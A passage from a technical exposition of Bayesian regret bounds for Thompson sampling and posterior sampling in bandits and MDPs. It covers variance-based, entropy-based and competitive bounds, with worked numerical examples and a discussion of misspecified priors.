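For matrices, "≤" means the variance is no larger in any direction. With a single weight and X = 1, the right-hand side is vσ²/(σ² + v), the Gaussian formula from the first example. For a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the theorem holds with equality. For other priors and noise distributions, the variance falls on average at least as fast as in the Gaussian case.

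The posterior mean has the smallest average squared error of any estimate based on the data, so it does at least as well as the best estimate that is linear in the new measurement. The error of the linear estimate depends only on means and variances, so the shape of the distributions doesn't matter.

The words "on average" are necessary. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.9 to a river with p = 1/10 and 0.1 to one with p = 1/2.

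| Result of one swim | Probability | Variance of p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swim | | 0.0144 |
| Success | 0.14 | 0.0367 |
| Failure | 0.86 | 0.0088 |
| Average over results | | 0.0127 |

A success more than doubles the variance because it makes the unlikely river a serious possibility. The average variance still falls to 0.0127, matching the formula. A lower average is enough for Bayesian regret because Bayesian regret is also an average.

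We can now add up the variances as before. The true prediction lies between 0 and H, so its posterior variance is at most H²/4. Li and Luo use H² as an upper limit on the noise variance at every step. In place of log(1 + Tv), the sum over K episodes contains

log det(I + KΓₕ) = log(1 + Kγ₁) + … + log(1 + Kγ_d)

where Γₕ is the prior covariance of the weights at step h and γ₁, …, γ_d are its eigenvalues. The total of the variances XᵀΓX at step h is at most 2H² log det(I + KΓₕ). The proof works backwards from the last episode. It can use the average reduction in variance because log det is concave, so that replacing a random covariance by its average can only raise the bound.

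### Where the confidence set goes

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality once more, to the HK steps of the whole run, gives Li and Luo's theorem:

Bayesian regret ≤ √( 2dH³K · Σₕ log det(I + KΓₕ) )

The conference version of Li and Luo's paper prints the formula without the 2, but the proof needs it in the form given here.

The decoupling lemma replaces the confidence set. The true and sampled weights are both draws from the posterior, so the posterior covariance directly bounds their average difference.

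| Confidence-set proof | Li and Luo's proof |
|---|---|
| Both environments lie in Cₖ, so the error is at most two widths | The average error is at most √(d × average posterior variance in direction X) |
| Widths shrink like 1/√N, whatever the prior | Variances start at the prior's and fall on average with each observation |
| Visit counts limit the sum of the widths | log det(I + KΓₕ) limits the sum of the variances |
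| Failures add a small term to the bound | No failure probability to choose |

Dropping the failure probability also removes the need for a union bound over time. If the weights have length at most B, the theorem implies a prior-free bound of √2 · d√(H⁴K log(1 + KB²)). Li and Luo note that this bound is smaller by a factor of √(log T) than the one Osband and Van Roy obtained from confidence sets in 2014.

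### Two regimes

Suppose there are d = 10 weights per step, H = 5 steps and K = 1,000,000 episodes, and Γₕ is v times the identity matrix at every step. Each log determinant is then 10 log(1 + Kv). Regret can never exceed HK = 5,000,000.

| Prior variance v | Bound on Bayesian regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,314,000 |
| 0.0001 | 760,000 |
| 0.000001 | 294,000 |
| 0.00000001 | 35,000 |

These figures are slightly too high for a real linear-mixture MDP. Transition probabilities add up to 1, which fixes one combination of the weights. With nine uncertain directions instead of ten, the bounds fall by about 5%.

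While Kv is small, log(1 + Kv) is close to Kv and the bound is about √2 · dH²K√v. It grows in proportion to K because the data add little to the prior, so the possible error stays about the same from one episode to the next. For v = 0.00000001, the regret bound is about 0.035 per episode, and this changes little until K approaches 100 million.

Once Kv is large, the bound is about √2 · dH²√(K log(Kv)), which is of order √(K log K) for a fixed v. The prior then affects only the logarithm. The advantage of a narrow prior therefore fades in relative terms as the agent collects data:

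| Episodes K | Bound per episode, v = 1 | Bound per episode, v = 0.000001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.7 | 0.35 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.31 | 0.29 | 4.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.076 | 2.0 |

The first entry exceeds 5, the most an agent can lose in an episode, so with the wide prior the bound is still useless after 10,000 episodes. With the narrow prior it is informative from the start.

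A small variance is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. If the prior in the two-state river allows only values of p between 0.4 and 0.5, swimming at steps 1 and 2 is always best and PSRL has no regret. The variance of p is still positive, so a variance-based bound is also positive. Bounds based on the entropy of the best action avoid this problem because that entropy is zero here.

### What the theorem requires

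The calculation assumes that the true weights are drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior is narrow and centered in the wrong place, the calculated bound can be small even though the agent performs badly. In the example with one Gaussian mean, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 0.00000001 but the true mean is 0.5, the posterior mean is only about 0.005 after a million observations. The posterior variance is still tiny, because it depends on the number of observations and not on their values.

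Independence between steps is also restrictive. It excludes a river whose current is the same at every step, since a swim at step 1 then provides information about a swim at step 2. Li and Luo also assume known rewards, although they say that extending their analysis to unknown rewards "poses no real difficulty".

The bound is larger than the minimax rate by a factor of √H because it uses H² as the upper limit on the noise variance at every step. UCBVI's variance-sensitive bonuses avoid this extra factor.

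At realistic scales, this factor may matter less than the logarithms. Goo and Hong's minimax bound for linear-mixture MDPs contains the fourth power of a logarithmic factor. In the example with a million episodes, with B and the unspecified constants set to 1, that fourth power is about 140,000, so the bound is far above the trivial limit of 5 million. Li and Luo's bound is below that limit even for v = 1.

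### A one-off cost for a wide prior

In a linear-mixture MDP, predictions stay between 0 and H, which limits how much a wide prior can increase regret. Rewards in a bandit with a Gaussian prior are unbounded. In the linear-Gaussian bandit, each action is a vector a of length at most r, and its reward is ⟨θ, a⟩ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The unknown θ has d components and a Gaussian prior with covariance Σ₀. The trace Tr(Σ₀) is the sum of the components' prior variances.

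For Thompson sampling in this bandit, Kalkanlı and Özgür proved a bound of order

d√( T(σ² + r²Tr(Σ₀)) · log(1 + T/d) )

Here the prior's spread multiplies √T, as if the initial uncertainty made every later pull more expensive. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, showed that the spread can be a separate term. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is

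σd√T + dr√Tr(Σ₀)

The table compares the two formulas, without constants and logarithms, for d = 10, T = 1,000,000, σ = r = 1 and a prior variance of v in each direction.

| v | Kalkanlı and Özgür | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,030 |
| 100 | 316,000 | 10,300 |
| 10,000 | 3,160,000 | 13,200 |

Including the theorem's omitted constants raises the first term of the newer bound from 10,000 to about 397,000 when v = 1.

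The case of one unknown mean shows why the prior's contribution to the bound should be additive. With noise variance 1 and prior variance v = 10,000, the posterior standard deviation is 100 before the first pull and just under 1 after it. Over T = 10,000 pulls, the standard deviations add up to at most √v + 2√T = 300. Adding up the variances first and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of about 10,000, because the initial variance dominates the sum.

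Zhu and colleagues avoid this loss by bounding the regret from two kinds of pull separately. When the variance of the predicted reward is more than twice the noise variance, one observation removes a large part of that variance. The total regret from such pulls is limited by how much the standard deviations can fall from their prior values. For all other pulls, the log-determinant argument applies as before.

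Their proof uses an ellipsoid around the sampled θ, with its shape set by the posterior covariance, instead of the decoupling lemma. Given the data, the true and sampled θ are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, so the posterior probability that the ellipsoid contains the true θ is easy to calculate. The ellipsoid is therefore a credible set, and unlike the confidence sets for PSRL, it is small from the start if the prior is narrow.

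For narrow priors, the new bound behaves much like Li and Luo's. Its first term also contains √(log(1 + r²vT/(dσ²))) when the prior variance is v in every direction. The term grows in proportion to T√v while T is well below dσ²/(r²v), and like √T, up to logarithmic factors, above that point. The two results therefore differ mainly in how they treat priors that are wide compared with the noise.

In general, no algorithm can avoid the one-off regret. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any vector of length r and the prior variance is the same in every direction, every algorithm has regret of at least order dr√Tr(Σ₀) once T is at least d. Each pull gives information about only one direction, so the agent needs about d pulls to try them all.

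They also prove a lower bound for long runs, which limits what a narrow prior can achieve:

Bayesian regret ≥ 0.80(d − 1)σ√T − (σ²/r) · √Tr(Σ₀) · Tr(Σ₀⁻¹)

The subtracted term is large when the prior is narrow. With d = 10, σ = r = 1 and v = 0.000001, the right-hand side becomes positive only after about 19 million pulls. After that the √T term dominates, so the narrow prior only delays the usual growth in regret. This depends on the set of actions. When the agent can choose any direction, each small error in θ leads to a slightly wrong action, whereas with a few fixed arms a small error often leaves the choice unchanged.

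Zhu and colleagues extend their upper bound to some non-Gaussian priors and noise distributions, but they too assume a correct prior. The bound also does not imply that Thompson sampling makes the best use of the prior. For random Gaussian actions and T proportional to d, *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) shows that choosing the best action under the posterior mean is optimal in the limit, while Thompson sampling's regret per pull is up to twice as high.

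Priors can also be informative through their correlations. *Structure, Not Belief* (2026) studies a bandit in which the agent picks several of d items at once, under a Gaussian prior that correlates their rewards. If τ² is the prior variance of each item, ρ the strength of the correlation and N the number of observations, the items' individual differences contribute at most half of the smaller of these two amounts to the information gain:

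(1 − ρ)τ²N/σ²  and  d log( 1 + (1 − ρ)τ²N/(dσ²) )

These are the same linear and logarithmic regimes as in Li and Luo's bound. A strong correlation keeps the first amount small for longer, and the agent can meanwhile learn about many items from a few.

### Prior dependence at the minimax rate

For the linear-Gaussian bandit, Zhu and colleagues give a bound that depends on the prior and grows at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. No published theorem appears to give a bound with both properties for MDPs.

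Li and Luo come close in an appendix. They show that when d is at least of order H and K is large, the noise variances over K episodes add up to order KH², where the main theorem allows for KH³. Used in the rest of their proof, this would give a bound of order

√( dH²K · Σₕ log det(I + dKΓₕ) )

With bounded weights, this bound is at most of order d√(H³K) up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate, and it still shrinks with the prior variance. The paper doesn't state it as a theorem. For very narrow priors, where both bounds grow in proportion to K, the extra d inside the determinant would make the new bound larger than the published one by a factor of about √(d/H).

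Goo and Hong cite a bound of order λH√(SAK) + T₀, proved by Moradipari and co-authors, for environments with S states and no linear structure. Both λ, which measures how much values can differ, and the initial period T₀ depend on the prior. The first term matches the minimax rate when λ is about √H, but λ can be as large as H + 1, and T₀ can be large for some priors.

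## Bounds that depend on the entropy of the prior or on the gaps it expects

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) bounds regret by the uncertainty about which arm is best, which can be zero even when the prior has a large variance.

### Entropy, information and the information ratio

Let a* be the best arm and q(a) the probability that it is arm a. The entropy of a* is

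Ent(a*) = − Σ q(a) log q(a)

with natural logarithms. It is 0 if one arm is certain to be the best and reaches its maximum, log A, if all A arms are equally likely to be.

The mutual information between a* and an observation Y is the average fall in entropy from seeing Y:

I(a*; Y) = Ent(a*) − E[ entropy of a* after seeing Y ]

A surprising observation can raise the entropy, but the average change is never an increase. We can also write the mutual information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

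I(a*; Y) = Σ q(b) D( Y if arm b is best ‖ Y )

An observation is therefore informative about the best arm if its distribution depends strongly on which arm is best.

The information ratio compares what a pull costs with what it teaches:

Γ = (expected regret of the pull)² / (information from the pull about a*)

Both quantities use the current posterior. If Γ is small, the agent can expect to lose a lot only on a pull from which it also expects to learn a lot.

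For example, suppose one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the agent's prior gives each arm an equal chance of being the better one. Thompson sampling picks an arm at random, so its expected regret is 0.25. Whatever reward it sees, one arm then has a 75% chance of being the better one, and the entropy of the better arm's identity falls from 0.693 to 0.562 nats. The information gain is therefore 0.131 nats, and the information ratio is 0.25² / 0.131 ≈ 0.48.

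### The entropy bound for bandits

Let m(a) be the expected reward of arm a given the data, and m(a|b) its expected reward if the agent also learned that arm b is best. Thompson sampling pulls arm a with probability q(a), and given the data its choice is independent of a*. Hence

expected regret = Σ q(a) ( m(a|a) − m(a) )

information = Σ Σ q(a) q(b) D( reward of a if b is best ‖ reward of a )

where the double sum runs over all pairs of arms a and b. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality says that (m(a|b) − m(a))² is at most half the corresponding divergence. This gives

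```
(expected regret)²  ≤  A Σ q(a)² ( m(a|a) − m(a) )²
                    ≤  A Σ Σ q(a) q(b) ( m(a|b) − m(a) )²
                    ≤  (A/2) × information
```

The first line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second adds the terms with b different from a, which cannot be negative, and the third uses Pinsker's inequality. The information ratio is therefore at most A/2 at every pull, under every prior.

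The expected regret of each pull is now at most √(A/2 × its information). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, to the T pulls, bounds the total by √(A/2 × T × total information). The entropy of a* starts at its prior value and can't fall below zero, so the pulls can't provide more information about a* than Ent(a*). The result is

Bayesian regret ≤ √( A · T · Ent(a*) / 2 )

The table shows the bound for A = 10 and T = 10,000.

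| Prior on which arm is best | Entropy | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| All arms equally likely | 2.30 | 339 |
| One arm 50%, the rest share 50% | 1.79 | 299 |
| One arm 90%, the rest share 10% | 0.54 | 165 |
| One arm 99%, the rest share 1% | 0.08 | 62 |

Under the last prior, an agent that always pulled the favourite arm could lose up to 100 (1% of 10,000). The entropy bound is also lower than this simple estimate.

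The best prior-free bound, √(2AT), is 447 here. The entropy bound is smaller whenever the entropy is below 4, as it always is with 54 or fewer arms. With 55 or more arms, all equally likely to be best, the entropy bound is larger by a factor of √(log A / 4). *A Bit Better?* (2021) traces this factor to how the proof measures information. Lattimore and Szepesvári avoid the factor by measuring the shift in the posterior with a function other than entropy.

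Entropy also reflects some of the links between arms that separate confidence intervals leave out. In the earlier example, the prior allows only two bandits, each with 100 arms. Russo and Van Roy note that A only has to count arms that could be the best, so here A is at most 2 and the entropy is at most log 2. For 10,000 pulls, the bound is 83, compared with 1,414 from √(2AT) with A = 100.

The ratio can be smaller than A/2 if pulling one arm gives the agent information about others. If each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the ratio is at most d/2. With 1,000 arms and 5 features, this lowers the bound on the ratio from 500 to 2.5. If every pull reveals the reward each arm would have given, the ratio is at most 1/2. The two-arm example fits this case because a reward from either arm carries the same information. Its ratio is 0.48, which is close to the limit.

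Russo and Van Roy show in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) that the last step of the proof works for any policy with a bounded information ratio. The algorithm they propose chooses its pulls to minimize this ratio, so its ratio never exceeds that of Thompson sampling and the same bounds hold for it.

The bound is weak when the arms' means are close together, because entropy doesn't measure how much they differ. If ten arms are equally likely to be the best but their means never differ by more than 0.001, an agent's regret over 10,000 pulls is at most 10. The entropy bound is still 339, whereas a variance-based bound can reflect the small differences.

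### Confidence widths made from information

In an MDP, the counterpart of the best arm is the best policy, and it is hard to quantify how much an episode reveals about that. Lu and Van Roy (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure information about the whole environment, θ. They turn it into intervals around the posterior mean of each arm's reward:

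posterior mean of a ± (c/2) √I(θ; reward of a)

Suppose c is large enough for the intervals to contain all the arms' true means with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/2. Then, for rewards between 0 and 1, optimism and posterior sampling both satisfy

expected regret of a pull ≤ c √(information about θ from the pull) + δ

As in the earlier proofs, the pulled arm's upper limit is at least as high as the best arm's. This always holds under optimism, and it holds on average under posterior sampling. The width of the pulled arm's interval therefore limits the regret from each pull, and summing over pulls gives a total regret of at most c√(T × total information) + δT.

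These intervals are credible sets because their probability guarantee is under the posterior. If an arm's mean has a Gaussian posterior with variance v and the noise has variance σ², a pull provides ½ log(1 + v/σ²) of information. When v is small, this is about v/(2σ²), so the interval's width is roughly proportional to the posterior standard deviation. The constant c comes from the Gaussian tail bound. Each arm's mean lies more than √(2v log(4A/δ)) from its posterior average with probability at most δ/(2A), so by a union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the A arms is at most δ/2.

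The prior determines how much there is to learn. For a coin with a uniform prior, 20 tosses provide about 1.15 nats of information about the probability of heads. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, they provide only about 0.09 nats, so the square root of the information, which appears in the regret bound, is about 3.5 times smaller. In a Gaussian linear bandit, the information depends on the prior through a logarithm like the one in the variance-based bounds.

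For MDPs, Lu and Van Roy assume independent Beta priors on rewards and independent Dirichlet priors on transitions. They split both the value error and the information gain into single steps and find, up to logarithms,

Bayesian regret ≤ order of H√(HK × total information)

The information is at most of order S²A, which gives HS√(AT), the rate that Osband and colleagues obtained for every prior. Lu and Van Roy conjecture, with support from their simulations, that the information is only of order SA under suitable conditions, which would remove the extra factor of √S. Their proof also requires every Dirichlet parameter to be at least 2/S, so it does not cover the prior with parameter 1/S used in the RiverSwim simulations.

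### Learning a coarser version of the environment

Much of the information about an environment doesn't affect what the agent should do. Suppose p in the two-state river can be any number between 0 and 1. Identifying p exactly would take infinite information, but for every p below 1/8 the best policy is to rest throughout, which earns 0.6, so the agent doesn't need to tell these rivers apart. Between 1/8 and 1/4, the best policy is to swim at step 1 only, which earns between 0.6 and 0.8. Above 1/4, the best policy is to swim at steps 1 and 2, which earns between 0.8 and 2.

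We can group rivers into 1 + 2 + 12 = 15 cells, each with a single best policy whose value varies by at most ε = 0.1 within the cell. The entropy of the cell is therefore at most log 15 ≈ 2.7. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) used this idea earlier for bandits, where the agent only has to learn a "blurry" version of the unknown parameter.

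In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, Hao and Lattimore (2022) bound regret for MDPs with known rewards and priors that are independent across steps. If the target is the whole environment, they bound the information ratio by 2SAH³ and the total information by 2S²AH log(SHK), which gives regret of order √(S³A²H⁴K), up to logarithms. If the target is only the cell containing the environment, the total information is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, which is of order SAH, and the regret bound falls to order √(S²A²H⁴K).

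Environments in the same cell can differ, so the cell alone doesn't determine the regret. The proof therefore replaces the true environment M with a surrogate M̃, whose distribution depends on M only through its cell. The information ratio uses the regret in M̃, and we have to show that this regret is at most ε below the regret in M.

Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found an error at this point. Hao and Lattimore had constructed the distribution of the surrogate with a lemma that does not apply. The corrected version chooses the surrogate by minimisation. For the policy πₖ that the agent draws, the true regret minus the regret in the surrogate is

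```
[ V(best(M), M) − V(best(M), M̃) ]  +  [ V(πₖ, M̃) − V(πₖ, M) ]
```

The first bracket is at most ε because M and M̃ lie in the same cell. To bound the second, we choose M̃ to be the environment in the cell where the policies the agent might draw earn the least on average. Given the data, πₖ is independent of M, so on average it earns at least as much in M as in M̃, and the mean of the second bracket is at most zero. In the river example, M̃ is the river with the lowest p in the cell.

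The error does not affect Hao and Lattimore's bound for learning the whole environment, because that proof uses no surrogate. Moradipari and colleagues also give counterexamples to Hao and Lattimore's analysis of linear MDPs. These MDPs can have infinitely many states, and the number of cells can depend on more than the number of features.

### What the corrected bound assumes

The bound of Moradipari and colleagues is of order λ√(HSAT) + T₀, up to logarithms. Each environment contributes the largest difference between the optimal values of two states at the same step, plus the largest range of its random rewards. λ is the root mean square of this sum over the prior. In the two-state river with p = 1/2, the far bank is worth 3 at step 1 and the near bank 1.3, a difference of 1.7. With p = 1/10, the difference is 2.4. If the two rivers are equally likely, λ is about 2.1, below the general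 limit of H + 1 = 4.

The theorem requires priors that are independent across steps and between rewards and transitions. It makes two further assumptions:

- With unlimited data from posterior sampling, some estimator identifies the true environment.
- In almost every environment, the best policy has a positive chance of visiting almost every state-action pair at every step.

The second assumption is severe because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state and so never visits the other state-action pairs. Moradipari and colleagues suggest meeting it by restricting the agent to policies that take a random action with small probability, in environments where every state can follow every other. Regret is then measured against the best policy of this restricted kind.

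Both assumptions serve to bound the information ratio. Let d(s, a, h) be the probability that the best policy visits pair (s, a) at step h. This probability depends on the environment. The bound on the ratio is roughly λ² times the sum of E[d²]/E[d] over all pairs and steps. Once the posterior has concentrated, d hardly varies, so each term is close to d and the sum is close to H. Early on, the best policy may visit very different pairs in different plausible environments, and the sum can be up to SA times larger.

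The smaller ratio therefore applies only in late episodes, and T₀ covers the earlier ones. T₀ doesn't grow with T, but Moradipari and colleagues warn that it could dominate the bound even for large T.

Their proof also replaces the entropy of the cell with the logarithm of the number of cells, which is the same for every prior on a given class of environments, so the prior affects the bound only through λ and T₀. Keeping the entropy would give a smaller bound for priors that concentrate on a few cells.

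### Worst cases that come from different priors

An information-theoretic bound can be extended to all priors by taking the largest possible information ratio and the largest possible entropy. Goo and Hong show that the resulting bound can be much too large, because the two maxima may belong to different priors.

Their example has three steps. The agent starts in a lobby and moves to one of A rooms at random. In each room, one of the A actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give none. Under one prior, the same unknown action is rewarded in every room. Under the other, the rewarded action is either action 1 or action 2, independently in each room.

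When the rooms share one right action, there is little to learn, but each failure rules out only one candidate. There is a lot to learn when the rooms are independent, although one visit is enough to identify the right action in a room. The table gives the figures for A = 100, with the vector of right actions as the learning target.

| Prior | Information ratio | Entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
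| Same action in every room | 17.5 | 4.6 | 81 |
| Independent rooms | 0.36 | 69.3 | 25 |
| Each maximum taken separately | 17.5 | 69.3 | 1,213 |

The regret bound is √(K × the product). Taking the maxima separately raises it by a factor of √(1,213/81) ≈ 3.9, although neither prior is that hard. For general A, this factor is of order √(S/log S), with S = A + 3 states.

The bound for a single prior still holds, because the ratio and the entropy then come from the same prior. The example rules out only one shortcut to prior-free bounds, and Goo and Hong's minimax theorem for PSRL does not use it.

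### Averaging a frequentist bound that keeps the gap

Averaging the UCRL2 bound over a prior gives a bound that depends on the expected diameter. Similarly, if a frequentist bandit bound depends on the gap g between two arms, averaging it can give a bound that depends on the prior distribution of g.

Such a bound follows from the confidence intervals we already have. Give each arm an interval of half-width √(log T / N) around its average reward after N pulls. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over both arms and all counts, some interval fails with probability at most 4/T, which adds at most 4 to the expected regret. If no interval fails, an optimistic agent pulls the worse arm only while twice its half-width is at least g, so while N is at most 4 log T / g². Each of these pulls costs g, so

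regret ≤ 4 log T / g + g + 4

A regret bound of order (log T)/g is useless when the gap g is tiny, but the regret also can't exceed gT. Leaving out constants, the regret is therefore at most the smaller of gT and (log T)/g. This bound is largest when the two quantities are equal, at g = √((log T)/T), where it is √(T log T).

Now suppose that the prior makes g uniform between 0 and 1. The average of the bound is

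½ log T + log T · log( √(T / log T) ) = ½ log T · (1 + log T − log log T)

where the first term comes from gaps below the crossing point and the second from gaps above it.

| Pulls T | Average over uniform gaps | Largest value for any gap | √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 83 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 3,717 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 194 | 143,956 | 31,623 |

With a million pulls, the average is about 84 without the factor of 4 and the smaller terms, and about 300 with them. The minimax rate is of order √T = 1,000. The hardest gap for a million pulls is about 0.004, and under a uniform prior the gap is rarely that small.

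The average depends on the prior. If the gap is uniform between 0.1 and 1, the average falls to 35 for a million pulls and grows only like log T. If the prior puts all its probability on gaps near √(log T / T), the average returns to the worst case. The priors that force regret of order √T on every algorithm place the gap close to 1/√T, so the hard prior changes with T. Under any fixed prior with a bounded density, gaps that small become less likely as T grows.

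The average in the example grows like ½(log T)². Lai showed in 1987 that, for sufficiently smooth priors, the lowest achievable Bayesian regret also grows like (log T)², with a constant that depends on how likely near-ties between arms are under the prior. His result holds in the limit of large T. Atsidakou, Kveton and co-authors (2023) proved upper bounds of this form for finite T.

### When the agent knows the gap

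The optimistic agent above doesn't use the prior, but information about the gap can also help an agent choose its pulls. Bubeck and Liu study two arms with unit-variance noise, where the agent knows the best arm's mean and the gap g but not which arm is which. They prove that a version of Thompson sampling that first pulls each arm once has regret of at most

g + 578/g

however long it runs. This holds for each of the two possible bandits separately, so it is a frequentist bound as well as a Bayesian one.

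In an ordinary bandit, pulling the best arm says nothing about the other arm, so the agent has to keep checking it, and these checks cause the log T term. Here, a reward from either arm helps to settle which is which. After t pulls, the posterior odds in favour of the wrong arm are

exp( −tg²/2 + noise )

whichever arms the agent has pulled. The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially once the noise is small by comparison, and the expected number of mistakes adds up to a finite total. The entropy bound misses this. The entropy of the best arm is log 2 at the start, so the bound grows like √T.

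The large constant, 578, limits the result's usefulness. For g = 0.1 the bound is about 5,780, and the agent's regret could not exceed that in its first 57,800 pulls however it chose. For unit-variance noise, the optimistic argument above gives a bound of about 16 log T / g, which is smaller until T reaches roughly 5 × 10¹⁵. Bubeck and Liu did not try to optimise the constant. They mention that an earlier algorithm for this problem has a bound of order 16/g, and in their small simulation Thompson sampling did better than that algorithm.

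They also show that regret stays bounded over time with more than two arms if the agent knows the best mean and a positive lower bound on the gap. They call the extension to arbitrary priors a challenging open problem.

### Comparing with the best policy for the same prior

All the bounds so far compare the agent with one that already knows the best arm. We can instead compare it with the best learner that starts from the same prior. An easy prior lowers that learner's regret too, so the guarantee adapts to the prior without a formula for entropy, variance or gaps.

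Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved such a guarantee. A mistake is a pull of any arm other than the best one. For every number of pulls T, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy:

E[ mistakes of Thompson sampling ] ≤ 2 · E[ mistakes of any policy ]

This confirms a conjecture from 2014, and no smaller factor is possible even with two arms. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof.

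If arm a is best with probability q(a), a single pull by Thompson sampling misses the best arm with probability 1 − Σ q(a)², while pulling the most likely arm misses it with probability 1 − max q(a). The first probability is at most twice the second, which explains the factor of 2 for a single pull. If one of ten arms has a 99% chance of being the best and the rest share 1%, the two probabilities are about 1.99% and 1%.

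Over many pulls, another policy may explore more cleverly and end up with better data. Sellke and Valiant handle this with a bound on the best policy's first pull. Let L(n) be the lowest expected number of mistakes over n pulls, and Lₐ(n) the lowest number if the agent first receives a free observation of arm a. They show that

L(n + 1) ≥ ½ (1 − Σ q(a)²) + Σ q(a) Lₐ(n)

The right-hand side describes an agent that chooses its first arm as Thompson sampling does, incurs only half the usual penalty for mistakes on that pull, and then plays optimally. Doubling both sides and arguing by induction on n gives the theorem. The proof of the inequality uses two independent draws of all the arms from the posterior and swaps the arms that the policy has not observed.

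The theorem requires the arms to be independent under the prior, so that pulling one gives no information about the others. This excludes Bubeck and Liu's example, in which every pull is informative about both arms. Rewards from the same arm may depend on each other, as long as the arm changes only when the agent pulls it. The guarantee also holds with discounting, where early mistakes count for more than later ones.

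Counting mistakes, unlike measuring regret, gives a pull that loses 0.001 in expected reward the same weight as one that loses 0.5. In the example with uniform gaps and a million pulls, the bound from the optimistic argument is nearly 15,000 mistakes on average but only about 300 in regret, because most of the mistakes occur when the arms are almost equally good. If every gap is certain to lie between g₁ and g₂ under the prior, Thompson sampling's regret is at most 2g₂/g₁ times that of any other policy. The theorem gives no such comparison without a positive lower limit on the gaps.

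## What a Bayesian bound says when the environment was not drawn from the prior

Every Bayesian bound so far averages over environments drawn from the agent's prior. In practice, an agent usually faces a single environment, and its prior is a guess. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how wrong the guess is and how long the agent runs.

### The order of the quantifiers

Write PSRL(φ) for posterior sampling with prior φ. A prior-free bound has the form

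for every prior φ: BayesRegret of PSRL(φ), averaged over φ, ≤ B

A worst-case guarantee for one chosen prior φ would have the form

for every environment M: Regret of PSRL(φ) in M ≤ B

In the first statement, changing the prior φ changes both the distribution over environments and the algorithm. If φ puts all its weight on a single environment M, the bound implies that regret in M is at most B, but only for an agent that knows M from the start, and such an agent has no regret anyway. UCRL2 takes no prior, so its guarantee holds for the same algorithm in every environment.

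The two-state river shows how much the two statements can differ. Suppose PSRL uses the earlier prior, with probability 0.999 on p = 1/10 and 0.001 on p = 1/2. Its Bayesian regret over 1,000 episodes is below 0.9. If p is in fact 1/2, the agent rests until it draws p = 1/2, and resting gives it no information about p. It has a 37% chance of never swimming in 1,000 episodes. Its regret from the episodes before its first swim averages 442, out of a possible 700. Even a successful first swim only multiplies the odds of p = 1/2 by five, so the agent then goes back to resting most of the time.

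### Dividing by the prior probability

Some of the guarantee carries over to single environments. If the prior allows countably many environments, Bayesian regret is the sum of φ(m) × Regret(m) over all of them, and no term is negative. Hence

Regret in M ≤ Bayesian regret / φ(M)

In an appendix, Osband and colleagues apply this argument to any family of MDPs with positive prior probability. Given that the true MDP belongs to the family, PSRL's regret divided by T^α goes to zero in probability for every α above ½. The growth rate in T therefore stays the same, but the constant can be very large.

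With ten arms and independent uniform priors on their means, the set of bandits whose means all lie within 0.05 of the true ones has prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing the entropy bound, which is at most 3.4√T here, by this probability gives a bound that exceeds T until T reaches about 10²¹. Even for larger T, it limits only the average regret over the set. A single bandit has probability zero under this prior, so the division gives no bound for it.

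Russo and Van Roy point out that, by Markov's inequality, the environments in which regret exceeds 20 times the Bayesian regret have a total prior probability of at most 5%. This is reassuring if we trust the prior, but the true environment may well be one of those environments.

Russo and Van Roy also consider an agent that acts on a prior φ while nature draws environments from another distribution μ. Its average regret is then

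average regret under μ ≤ (largest value of μ/φ) × average regret under φ

where μ/φ is the ratio of the two densities. The last factor is an ordinary Bayesian regret with a correct prior. If μ puts all its weight on one environment M, the ratio is 1/φ(M) and we are back at the division above.

| Environments come from | Agent's prior | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, Beta(50, 50) | Uniform | 8.0 |
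| Ten arms, each Beta(50, 50) | Uniform for each arm | About 1 billion |
| One arm, uniform | Beta(50, 50) | Infinite |
| Gaussian, mean 0.1, variance 1 | Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | Infinite |
| River with p = 1/2 in 0.1% of cases, otherwise p = 1/10 | Certain that p = 1/10 | Infinite |

The inequality gives a smaller factor when the prior is too wide than when it is too narrow, but the ratios of independent arms multiply, so with more arms even a wide prior soon makes the factor too large to be useful. Regret can be low even when the ratio is infinite. In the last row, which is the earlier case of the agent that always rests, the average regret is only 0.7. In the Gaussian row, the two priors are almost the same, and the ratio is infinite because it compares their densities far out in the tails, where environments almost never fall.

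### Two arms and two models

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out the exact price of a bad prior in the smallest interesting case. There are two arms and two candidate models of their rewards, one of which is true. Let w be the prior probability of the true model. In the worst case over pairs of models, the frequentist regret of Thompson sampling is of order

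√(T/w) when w is small, and √((1 − w)T) when w is close to 1

The upper bounds assume that the probability of any reward under one model is at most s times its probability under the other, and their constants grow with s. The lower bounds hold without this assumption.

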